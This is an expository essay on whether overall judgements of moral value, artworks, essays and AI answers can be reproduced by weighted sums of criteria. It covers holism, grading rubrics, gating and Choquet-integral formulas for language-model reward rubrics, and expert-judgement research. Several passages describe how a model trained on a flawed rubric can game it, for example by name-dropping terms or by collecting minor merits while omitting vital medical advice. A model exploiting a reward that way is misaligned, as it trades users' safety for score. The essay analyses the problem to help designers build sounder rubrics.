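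Dancy concluded from holism that morality doesn't depend on principles. His examples don't establish this much bigger claim, because a principle can have conditions written into it. On one reading of Kant, happiness counts in favour of an act whenever the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. The effect of happiness then varies as a holist expects, but it varies according to a rule. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such rule would hold only by a "cosmic accident". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply were being a pleasure without malice, the rule would not be accidental.

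Selim Berker raises a further difficulty for particularists, as Dancy and his allies are known. They seem to hold that no finite rule determines the verdict from the reasons in a case, but they also explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. Berker argues that if there is no general account of how reasons combine, it is hard to say what "counts in favour" means.

The funny remark and the bluffing game are evidence against giving each feature one fixed weight, but a critic of weighted sums can still accept more complicated rules.

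### Whether the parts change or the whole adds something

Moore and Dancy agree that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values its parts have on their own. Moore kept the value of each part fixed and gave the whole an extra value. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy let the parts change in value from one setting to another.

Hurka points out that the two explanations can always reach the same total. In the punishment example, Moore's explanation gives −10 − 4 + 6 = −8. In the other explanation, pain is worth −4 in general but +2 when the sufferer deserves it, which gives −10 + 2 = −8. We therefore couldn't decide between them from any number of verdicts on whole situations.

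Hurka decides by asking how a decent person would feel about deserved pain. If the pain were simply good, the right response would be only pleasure. He thinks a better response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with distress at the suffering. This fits Moore's version, in which the pain stays bad. Other cases seem to favour Dancy. Pleasure is a standard example of something good in itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* notes that many people deny there is anything good about pleasure in someone else's pain. Moore's approach would have to count that pleasure as good and offset it with a large negative value for the whole.

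Dancy defends his version by appealing to a link between values and reasons. In *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), Brown defends Moore's version by appealing to a link between values and reasons that Dancy himself accepts. Brown adds that letting a part's value vary multiplies values needlessly. The dispute matters for understanding what a part is worth, but not for a marker or critic who wants to know whether fixed scores for the parts will add up to the right total, since on both accounts they may not.

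### Critics and markers

In aesthetics, the problem begins with establishing the judgements that would be added up. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic*, distinguished purely evaluative verdicts from aesthetic judgements, such as that a painting is graceful, and from non-aesthetic ones, such as that it has a curved line. He concluded that no rules or mechanical procedure can establish an aesthetic judgement. We can list every line and colour in a painting and still have to look at it to see whether it is graceful.

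In "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics", Sibley held that some properties, such as grace and comedy, in general count in favour of a work, although they can harm a particular one, as a comic scene may weaken a tragedy. Most readers have taken this to mean that criticism rests on general reasons. *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010) re-examines that reading by drawing on the debate about Dancy, which distinguishes whether there are general principles from whether reasons always count in the same direction.

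Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes how this conflict arises when universities grade essays, designs, performances and other work with no single correct answer. Many universities tell students the criteria in advance, and markers score each one and combine the scores by a formula. Sadler reports that experienced markers often disagree with the result when they judge the work as a whole. They may think an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or think another mediocre although it does well on all of them.

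Some markers accept the formula's grade. Others trust their overall impression and change the criterion scores until the total matches it. They don't like to talk about this, since it could look like fudging. A 1963 book on school compositions already described inexperienced markers who decided the total from their general impression and then shared out the points to match.

Sometimes the marker can't say what makes an essay better than its scores. At other times she knows that it has a merit that isn't among the listed criteria. The university has in effect promised students that only those criteria will count, so she can't give credit for the merit, but the grade seems wrong to her without it.

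If the list leaves out a merit, a longer list might fix the problem, and the scores could still be added in the same way. The stronger claim is that even a complete list would fail because quality depends on how the merits combine. Sadler also believes this. He argues, for instance, that good presentation can't make up for an essay that barely addresses the question, and that in such a case the presentation shouldn't earn any credit.

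Sadler drew his observations from conversations with academics and doesn't say how often the conflicts occur. He also acknowledges that there is no independent way to check a grade. When the two grades disagree, the overall impression could be wrong. He lists several of its known weaknesses: markers give an average essay a lower mark after a run of excellent ones, they let what they know about a student affect the grade, and their standards drift as they work through a pile.

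### Naming the combination

A defender of sums can answer many of these cases by counting the combination as another item in the sum. In Chisholm's case, that item is variety. If variety is worth more than the painting's small advantage over the music, the music and a painting together score higher than two paintings, as they should.

The same reply works for the table of virtue and happiness. Oddie replaces happiness with desert, which a person has if she is virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Give virtue a value of 4 and desert a value of 2:

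| | Virtue | Desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every total matches. Desert has the interaction built into it, as "suitable length" did for the judge who wants detail only in accurate answers. That needn't be a fault, because variety and desert are things people name and care about, and they turn up in many situations. Once we settle what they are worth, we can apply the same values to cases we haven't judged yet.

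But nothing limits the reply to properties like these. Whenever the sum comes out wrong, a defender of the reply could count "the special way in which these features go together here" as another property and give it whatever value makes the total correct.

### How any verdicts can be made to add up

Brown proves that the value of a whole can always be written as a sum of the values of its parts, if we are free to choose the parts. He treats one claim as part of another if the second entails the first, so "she is virtuous" is part of "she is virtuous and happy". He then warns against counting anything twice. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is just X, so everything would have to be worth zero. On his account, "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" also overlap, because both entail "she is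 virtuous or happy", and adding their values counts this shared part twice.

The parts that never overlap turn out to be denials. Each of the four possible people in the example fits three of them, because she is one of the four and is not any of the other three. Brown's formula gives these values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
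| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

A virtuous and happy person fits the last three parts, whose values add up to 6. A vicious and happy person fits the first three, whose values add up to 0. The sums for the other two people also match their verdicts. To find each part's value, we divide the sum of the four verdicts, 12, by 3 and subtract the verdict on the combination that the part rules out. This works for any four verdicts, including Kant's in reverse. With n possible wholes, we divide the sum of their values by n − 1 instead of 3.

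Brown concludes that asking whether value is additive is pointless when the parts are properties or claims, because these can't exist alone. Nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red, and nobody can be "not both virtuous and happy" without being virtuous but not happy, happy but not virtuous, or neither. In practice we care about the complete combinations, and additivity allows them to have any values.

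Brown thinks the question is a real one for physical parts. A painting might be good because its two halves contrast. We could cut it in two and hang either half on its own, but neither would contain the contrast. We can judge the value of each half separately, and the two values don't add up to the value of the whole painting. The criteria on a marker's list, however, are properties, and he finds the question empty for properties.

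This rescues the weighted sum only in a sense that is no use to a marker. We needed the four verdicts to work out the four values, and we can't use those values to predict the verdict on a fifth case. Brown considers the related objection that this is cheating, because the values of the parts ought to explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers can match, and that he finds the explanatory view very implausible anyway.

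Most moral philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that some enormous function maps a full description of any situation to the correct moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that this function isn't a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail, consists of an immense list of alternatives and explains nothing. A sum whose parts we derive from the verdicts has the same defects.

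Oddie's version of additivity is stricter. There must be at least two features, any level of one must be able to occur with any level of another, and together they must pick out every possible whole. Value is additive if the values of some such set of features add up to the value of each whole. Virtue and desert meet this test, but some patterns of value fail it. Suppose the combination of virtue and happiness is better than the other three cases, which are equally good. Let the best case have features X and Y. It is better than the case with only X, so Y must add value. But the case with only Y is no better than the case with neither, so Y must add nothing. This contradiction arises however we choose the features.

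Moore's example follows the same pattern in its most extreme version, where an unseen beautiful object has no value and neither does awareness of a dull one. So his surplus fits into a sum in Brown's sense but not in Oddie's.

Brown objects that Oddie's restrictions are arbitrary. For example, if there are exactly five possible wholes, they can't be divided into independent features, because five is a prime number. This is awkward for an account of what "additive" means, but it is hardly a drawback for someone drawing up criteria, because the purpose of a list of criteria is to score each work separately on several features.

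### Finer descriptions and default directions

A related reply is that the original features were too crude. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music, but doesn't like doing both at once, because he then can't concentrate on either. He points out that cycling and music were never the only things that mattered to him. If we also count his concentration, the values may still add up.

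Some philosophers defend atomism about reasons in the same way. They say that what Dancy calls a reason is only part of one. On their view, the full reason to make the remark is that it is funny, harmless and addressed to people who will enjoy it, and this full reason always counts in favour of making it. Dancy rejects this because he thinks the conditions that allow a feature to be a reason are not part of the reason.

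More detailed descriptions apply less often, and A. W. Price has raised the worry that if each full reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason may seldom occur twice. A weighted sum would then not work, because a weight is useful only if the same feature comes up again. Schwarz's concentration easily meets this condition, since it matters to reading and conversation as much as to cycling, but "funny at this party, to these guests, after that toast" would not.

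Another reply accepts that a feature can count in favour in one case and against in another, but holds that it normally counts one way. Dancy allowed that pain might be bad by default, meaning that its badness needs no further explanation but any exception does. Sibley held a similar view of grace and comedy. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity argues that some considerations vary in direction while others never do.

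Defaults are a good guide to whether a criterion's weight should be positive or negative, but a single weight still can't represent a criterion whose effect reverses. If comedy improves most plays and spoils some tragedies, a single positive weight will be wrong about those tragedies. How much this matters depends on how many such tragedies there are and how badly comedy damages them. Philosophers mostly argue from single cases, which don't show either. Defaults also don't indicate the size of an effect, since comedy might improve two plays by very different amounts.

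### A short list fixed in advance

Defenders of sums can't be refuted if they may add a new property after every counterexample, and neither can their opponents if they may appeal to a quality that nobody can describe. To make a testable claim, someone has to write down a short list of criteria before seeing the works, then use the same criteria and weights for all of them.

The list of criteria has to be short, or the claim that a verdict is a weighted sum becomes trivial again. Sadler notes that published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but that he once collected more than 50 from various sources. With 50 criteria and 30 essays, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the marks exactly, even if the marks are random. The list also can't include "overall quality", because that is the verdict itself.

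The scores on the criteria must also be independent of the verdict. If markers adjust the scores until the total agrees with their overall impression, the sum will fit closely, but the fit won't be evidence that the verdict is a weighted sum. One remedy is to have different people give the scores and the overall grade.

Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is sufficient if it meets two conditions. Nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, and nobody can find or invent a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. The first condition is too strict as a test of weighted sums, because a sum lets great originality make up for untidy referencing, so an essay could have the highest total in the class without excelling at everything. The second is a better test. Any weighted sum with positive weights must give a high total to an essay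 that scores near the top on every criterion, so the sum fails if a marker rightly finds that essay mediocre.

An even simpler failure occurs when a marker judges one work better overall than another although it doesn't score higher on any criterion. No positive weights can account for that. The marker may have made a mistake, the list may lack a criterion, or the merits may interact. To tell these apart, we can ask her to judge the pair again. If she stands by her verdict, we can add the criterion she thinks is missing and test the longer list on works that nobody used in choosing it. If the longer list accounts for her verdicts on those works, the original list was simply incomplete. If each new batch of works requires yet another criterion, the people who say that quality lies in the whole have a much stronger case.

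## How weighted sums go wrong when criteria interact, and formulas that allow for it

A weighted sum can include every criterion that matters and still give wrong totals, because the criteria may interact. Some of these errors can be fixed by changing the weights or by letting a criterion's contribution follow a curve instead of a straight line, but others require a new formula.

### How the totals go wrong

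Compensation does the most harm when points for minor things make up for a fatal flaw. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever and a stiff neck. A rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to go to hospital at once, and 1 point for each of ten smaller things, such as advice about fluids. A dangerous answer that leaves out only the hospital gets 10 points out of 15, while an answer with the hospital and three smaller things gets 8. To rule this out, the hospital would need more points than all the other criteria together, which here means more than 10. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics that leaving out an "Essential" item invalidates the response, but under their weights two "Important" items outweigh an Essential one.

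A weighted sum can also give credit for meeting one criterion when the answer fails another that it depends on. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of an answer that gets points for using evidence even though its facts are wrong. If accurate facts are worth 4 points and good use of evidence is worth 3, an answer that argues carefully from invented facts still gets the 3. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. For example, a penalty for not mentioning medical uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

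A weighted sum gives double credit when criteria overlap. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, imagines an examiner who gives statistics a weight of 0.3, probability 0.3 and algebra 0.4. Students who are good at statistics are usually good at probability too. With marks out of 20, a student who gets 18, 18 and 10 totals 14.8, while one who gets 10, 10 and 18 totals 13.2, although algebra is the most important subject. If the marks in statistics and probability always agreed, the examiner could solve the problem by lowering both weights. But a correlation doesn't prove that the extra credit is undeserved, since someone might value two merits separately even if they usually occur together.

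Some criteria are worth something only when they are met together. The right drug is little use at the wrong dose, and vice versa. Suppose getting both right is worth 10 and anything less is worth 0. *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004) calls such criteria complementary. It calls criteria substitutive if meeting either one is enough, as when an explanation needs a diagram or a worked example but not both. Suppose here that having either or both is worth 10 and having neither is worth 0. If we fit a weighted sum to four answers, one for each combination of criteria met and unmet, we get weights of 5 and 5 in both cases, and only the constant differs. The weights therefore don't show whether the judge requires both criteria or only one.

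Diminishing returns are easier to handle. Suppose one example in an explanation is worth 5 points, a second adds 2 and a third adds 1, while a summary is worth 3. Adding an example is better than adding a summary if the explanation has no examples yet, but worse if it already has one. No fixed weight per example can match this, because it would have to be above 3 in the first case and below 3 in the second. A curve that gives 0, 5, 7 and 8 points for zero to three examples solves this, and the total is still a sum.

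A curve doesn't help if a criterion raises the score on one task and lowers it on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that breadth is the goal on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, but that extra material in clinical answers can bury the urgent advice. Suppose extra length adds 2 points to a research answer and takes 2 points off an answer about an emergency. If half the questions are of each kind, the fitted weight for length is zero, so the weighted sum is off by 2 points for every longer answer.

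### The balanced answer that no weights select

Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on correctness and clarity. A judge who needs both qualities will choose (4, 4), but no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks it first. If the weights add to one, (4, 4) always totals 4, while at least one of the other answers totals 5 or more because at least one weight must be 0.5 or more.

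The reason is that a point halfway between the two lopsided answers would score (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both criteria. The weighted total of this midpoint is the average of the two answers' totals, so at least one of them must total as much as (5, 5), and therefore more than (4, 4). Lust's *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts* gives an example with three criteria and the options (18, 10, 10), (10, 18, 10), (10, 10, 18) and (14, 12, 11). A mixture of half the first option and a quarter of each of the next two scores (14, 12, 12). This is at least as good as (14, 12, 11) on every criterion, so (14, 12, 11) can never have the highest weighted sum.

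Researchers in optimisation call such options unsupported. As *ParetoChat* (2026) explains, an option is unsupported if no other option dominates it but no weighted sum selects it either. This can happen when the set of options has gaps or dents, and a handful of separate answers usually has gaps. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, states a theorem that in a set without dents, any option that no other beats on every criterion comes first, or ties for first, under some set of weights.

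The judge's choice of (4, 4) doesn't prove that her criteria interact. If we take the square root of each score before adding, the balanced answer totals 4 and the lopsided ones about 3.2 each. So her choice rules out a weighted sum of the raw scores, but not a sum in which each score is first transformed by its own curve.

### Gates and all-or-nothing groups

A gate is a criterion that an answer must meet before any other criterion earns credit. The formula is

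score = g × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

where g is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. With a gate on the hospital advice, the dangerous answer about the baby drops from 10 points to 0, while the safer answer keeps its 8.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that allows for partial success. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 1, and the gate, g, is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Another gate sets the score to 0 for faults such as endless repetition. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted score by a series of pass/fail constraints, so breaking any of them makes the score 0.

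Gates have two drawbacks. They give every failing answer the same score, whether it narrowly misses or is nonsense. They also compound the judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer should pass all five gates, and the judge passes it at each one 95% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the answer gets through all five only 77% of the time.

Lv and colleagues soften the gate by using probabilities. If p is the estimated probability that the answer meets a criterion, and q is the probability that it meets the prerequisite, the criterion's adjusted score is

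p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where λ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence, and accurate facts are a strong prerequisite. If the facts have a 0.5 chance of being right, the score falls to 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. If the chance is only 0.1, it falls to about 0.25. A plain sum would count 0.9 in both cases.

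An all-or-nothing group is a set of criteria that earn credit only if the answer meets all of them:

group score = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Each m is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a group has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only two of them scores 0 for the group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides medical rubrics into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, then adds up the group scores. A success in one group can therefore make up for a failure in another, but meeting one criterion can't make up for failing another in the same group.

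The gain from improving on one criterion then depends on how often the model meets the others in its group. Suppose a model meets each of the other two criteria half the time, independently. It meets both only a quarter of the time, so each additional case in which it meets the third adds, on average, a quarter of the group's credit. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the average gain is 81%.

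The researchers also checked the incentives directly by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the score changed. In one version, they grouped the original criteria without rewording them. In another, they rewrote each group as a single description and added a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
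|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording alone raised an answer's score by about 1 point, so the smallest differences mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its key advice and gaining a medical term. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for name-dropping, but the unnecessary test lowered the score substantially only once the failure clauses were added. Deleting the key advice lowered the score fairly little under every formula, perhaps because many of the answers had already failed the group that advice belonged to.

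Very large groups have the same drawback as gates. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group for training, every answer got the same score in about two thirds of the batches, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

### Products and minimums

Multiplying the scores also penalises lopsided answers. The usual version raises each score to the power of its weight:

V = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ

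With two weights of 0.5, this is the square root of the product. The answer (10, 0) gets 0 and (4, 4) gets 4. An answer with (9, 1) gets 3, although its average is 5. When all the scores are positive, the formula ranks answers the same way as a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms. A zero has no logarithm, and it makes the overall score 0, like a failed gate.

The minimum goes further by counting only the worst score. It gives 0 to (10, 0) and 4 to (4, 4), but it also gives 4 to (4, 10), so a better score on the stronger criterion doesn't raise the overall score.

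Rules like this can select options that a weighted sum misses. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) picks the path whose largest weighted cost is smallest. With suitable weights, this rule can select any path that no other path dominates. If we treat points lost from a perfect 10 as costs, the lopsided answers have a largest cost of 10 and the balanced one has a largest cost of 6, so the rule picks (4, 4).

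### Interaction terms and weights that depend on context

A more flexible repair is to keep the weighted sum and add a term for each pair of criteria that interact. For two criteria, this gives

V = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁₂s₁s₂

where c is a constant. This can represent the judge who prefers detail in accurate answers and brevity in inaccurate ones, and whose values for the four kinds of answer ran from 1 to 4. Let a be 1 for an accurate answer and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one. Then 2 + a − d + 2ad matches all her values. An accurate, detailed answer gets 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 4, and an inaccurate, detailed one gets 2 − 1 = 1.

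The weights in such a formula are easy to misread. The −1 for detail is the effect of detail only when the answer is inaccurate (a = 0), so it doesn't mean that she dislikes detail in general. If we coded inaccurate answers as −½ and accurate ones as ½, the weight for detail would be 0, though the formula would make exactly the same predictions.

When the task decides how a criterion counts, we can make the weights themselves depend on context:

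V = w₁(c)s₁ + … + wₖ(c)sₖ

Here c stands for the kind of task. Length could have a positive weight for research questions and a negative one for emergencies. The total is an ordinary weighted sum within each kind of task, so it is easy to read, but someone has to classify the tasks correctly.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that always apply and 36 that apply only to some tasks. If a criterion doesn't apply, the other criteria in its category share its weight, so the category's total stays the same. One category has 7% of the total weight and contains seven criteria, two of them conditional. If those criteria were weighted equally, each would get 1% when all seven applied and 1.4% when only five did.

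*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns rubrics into short computer programs, which can contain any condition the rubric's writer chooses. In one example, a question that mentions a penicillin allergy activates extra rules. These reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning.

Weights can also change as a model learns. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fully a model's better answers already satisfy each criterion, then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly the square of the remaining gap. If the estimates are 90% for fluency and 50% for following a difficult instruction, the multipliers are about 0.01 and 0.25. Across three models, this method raised average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed rule. The new weights reflect where the model has room to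 improve, so they don't measure how much fluency matters to a reader.

### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion. The empty group has weight 0, the group of all criteria has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group can never lower the group's weight. The integral comes from work Gustave Choquet published in 1953, and Grabisch and Labreuche date its use in decisions with several criteria to the early 1990s.

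To calculate the overall score, we start with the answer's lowest score on any criterion and multiply it by 1, because the answer scores at least that high on every criterion. We then take the increase from that score to the next lowest, multiply it by the weight of the group of criteria on which the answer reaches the higher score, and add the result to the total. We repeat this for each increase up to the highest score.

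Suppose correctness and clarity each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together. The answer (10, 0) reaches 0 on both criteria and then rises by 10 on correctness alone:

0 × 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 3

The answer (4, 4) scores 4 on both criteria, with no further steps to add, so its total is 4 × 1 = 4 and it ranks first. An answer with (10, 4) would score 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8, so the extra correctness still counts, but at a lower rate. In Lust's example, with a weight of 0.2 for each criterion alone and 0.4 for each pair, the three lopsided options score 11.6 each and the balanced one scores 11.8.

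If the weight of each group is just the sum of its members' weights, the Choquet integral becomes an ordinary weighted sum. Marichal shows that in general it is a weighted sum with extra terms for the minimum of the scores in each group. For correctness x and clarity y, the example comes to

0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4 min(x, y)

The 0.4 is what the pair is worth beyond its two members. Such a term is positive for complementary criteria and negative for criteria that overlap or can replace each other. Marichal uses minimums because they scale in proportion to the marks. Multiplying all the marks by 10 makes the minimum 10 times larger but a product of two marks 100 times larger.

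A negative term prevents double credit. Suppose statistics and probability each have a weight of 0.3 alone, but the pair has a weight of only 0.4. The student with 18, 18 and 10 now scores 10 × 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 13.2, the same as the student who excels at algebra.

Grabisch and Labreuche give another example, in which a university director compares applicants to a management course on marks out of 20. If an applicant is good at mathematics, the director cares more about languages than statistics. If an applicant is weak at mathematics, statistics matters more. He therefore prefers B to A and C to D:

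| Applicant | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 | 11.8 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 9 | 12.2 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 | 9.0 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 9 | 8.6 |

In a weighted sum, A's lead over B would have to equal C's lead over D, because both pairs differ by the same marks in statistics and languages. The Choquet scores in the table have the right order. They use weights of 0.4 for mathematics alone, 0.4 for statistics alone, 0.6 for mathematics and statistics together, and 0.6 for statistics and languages together.

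In its standard form, the Choquet integral can't represent a judge who likes length in one task and dislikes it in another, because a higher score on a criterion can never lower the total. It also puts the marks in order, so they must be comparable across criteria. A weighted sum can combine a car's fuel consumption with its top speed once we choose a rate of exchange. The Choquet integral would first require us to say whether 5 litres per 100 km is better or worse than 200 km/h, and Grabisch and Labreuche doubt that people can usually answer that.

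### What the extra terms cost

The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of criteria:

| Yes/no criteria | Single criteria | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

Ten criteria therefore need 10 weights for a plain sum and another 45 terms to cover every pair. The last column counts every non-empty group, including single criteria and pairs. With all 1,023 terms and a constant, a formula can reproduce any set of verdicts on the 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures, so we would learn nothing about the judge from a perfect fit.

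A common compromise is to include interactions between pairs of criteria but not larger groups. This version of the Choquet integral has one value per criterion and one per pair, or 55 for ten criteria (*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions*, 2018). Grabisch and Labreuche consider this version sufficient for most practical purposes, partly because people find it hard to understand interactions among more than two criteria. *RIGA* (2023) notes that the Choquet integral is a weighted sum of minimums, so we can calculate the minimum for each pair and then estimate the pair weights by regression, like any other weights.

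Estimating interactions takes more data than estimating single weights, even when there are only a few interactions. Suppose an experiment has equal numbers of answers with each combination of two yes/no criteria. The effect of one criterion is a difference between two averages, each based on half the answers. The interaction is a difference between two differences, which involves four averages, each based on a quarter of the answers. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so we need four times as many answers to estimate it equally precisely. If the interaction is also half as large as the effect of the single criterion, we need 16 times as many answers to detect it equally reliably.

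Real collections of answers are rarely so evenly balanced. If answers fail each of two criteria 5% of the time, independently, only 1 in 400 fails both. A thousand graded answers would contain two or three such cases, too few to learn how much worse a double failure is.

Asking the judge directly is no easier. Ten criteria have 1,024 combinations of good and bad levels, and comparing every pair would take more than half a million questions. Grabisch and Labreuche report that when researchers fitted all the group weights to too few examples, many weights ended up close to 0 or 1 for no good reason. One remedy they describe starts from equal weights and changes them only where the examples require it.

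Richer formulas are also harder to check. With a plain sum, a teacher can tell a student that they lost two marks for the missing reference. With pair terms, the number of marks lost depends on what else is in the essay. Dhole and colleagues expect a similar trade-off between how much a program can express and how easily people can read it. They also found that a language model had written a scoring function with a stated maximum of 20 points, although its positive parts added up to only 19.

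### When a plain sum is the better choice

Interactions between criteria may not matter for the answers we need to compare. If every answer passes a gate, the gate doesn't affect the comparison. If all the answers are accurate, the judge who wants detail only in accurate answers always prefers more detail, so a single positive weight on detail is enough.

Lust tried to measure how often the Choquet integral is needed. He drew its group weights at random and calculated the chance that the winner would be an option no weighted sum could select. The chance is at most 25% with two criteria and about 44% with three, and the maximum approaches 100% as the number of criteria grows. These maximums apply only to sets of options that Lust constructed to make the chance as high as possible, and for some other sets the chance is zero.

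The evidence from language models is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither reweighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy consistently improved the results. When Lv and colleagues trained two models, strict gates led to average scores of about 64, compared with more than 66 for the plain sum, but a softer version of the gates reached 72.6 and 73.9. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a veto rule and a minimum-score rule each averaged roughly 3 to 4 points below equal weights on all three models. So a designer who knows that two criteria interact can still make the results worse by choosing too harsh a formula.

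With a few hundred graded answers and no strong reason to expect a particular interaction, a plain sum is usually the safer choice. If there is one obvious fatal flaw, it makes more sense to add a single gate for it than a term for each of the 45 pairs of criteria, and then to check whether the gate improves predictions on answers not used to design it.

The case for a richer formula is stronger when a model trains on the score. Yu and colleagues point out that a scoring error adds noise when we grade a fixed set of answers, but becomes an incentive during training. The same is true of a bad rule for combining criteria. A rubric that lets ten small merits make up for missing hospital advice may rank existing answers well if few of them leave that advice out. But a model that trains on it can learn to write answers that have the small merits and omit the advice.

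## How well weighted sums reproduce the judgements of human experts

Psychologists have also argued about whether an overall judgement is a sum of its parts, using experiments. In 1946 Solomon Asch gave people a list of traits describing an imaginary person, including intelligent, industrious and cautious, and asked for their impression. One group's list included "warm", and another's had "cold" instead. The swap changed how people described the person and which further traits they thought he had. Asch concluded that people form one coherent impression, in which each trait takes part of its meaning from the others. For example, intelligence might come across as wisdom in a warm person and as cunning in a cold one.

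Norman Anderson defended the opposite view in a series of papers from 1962 onwards. He held that each trait keeps its own value and that people take a weighted average of these values.

Asch's result fits both views. If "warm" has a high value, "cold" has a low one and both have a large weight, a weighted average will also change a lot when one replaces the other. To decide between the views, we would have to use the test for independence: make the same swap in several different lists and see whether its effect depends on the other traits.

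Many later writers cited Asch for the claim that warmth counts for more than competence in people's impressions. Nauts, Langner and colleagues, in *Forming impressions of personality*, point out that this doesn't fit his view of impressions as wholes. A trait that counted most in every list would have a large fixed weight. When they repeated his work, they found no evidence that warmth comes first. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to repeat Asch's experiments, lists theirs as a failed replication and a 2024 attempt as mixed. Neither outcome settles the dispute between Asch and Anderson, because Asch's view that no trait has a fixed importance could be true even if warmth doesn't come first.

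### Averaging and adding

Averaging and adding give different results when people know more about one person than about another. In Anderson's formula, the impression is

(w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₖ)

where s₀ is the impression people start with before they learn anything, and w₀ is its weight. Suppose that a very good trait is worth 3, a mildly good one is worth 1, the starting impression is worth 0, and all the weights are 1.

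| Values of the traits | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 2.4 |

Adding two mildly good traits to two very good ones raises the sum but lowers the average. Anderson reported in 1965 that adding mildly favourable adjectives to very favourable ones did not raise people's ratings, which favours averaging over summing. Four very good traits still make a better impression than two, because the average includes a neutral starting impression that counts for less as traits are added.

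If a judge scores every item on the same criteria with the same weights, a weighted average is the weighted sum divided by a constant, plus a fixed contribution from the starting impression, so nobody could tell the two rules apart. Most studies of experts work this way, so a good fit for a weighted sum is equally good evidence for a weighted average.

### The lens model

Experts usually judge something that has a true answer, such as whether a patient is ill or a company will fail. The lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinicians in 1955, compares the expert's verdicts with the true answers, or outcomes. (Psychologists call the outcome "the criterion" and the criteria "cues".) *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's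 disease, in which the outcome was how many months each patient survived and the criteria were nine features of the biopsy slide.

The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same criteria. One predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the expert's verdicts. The lens model equation then splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

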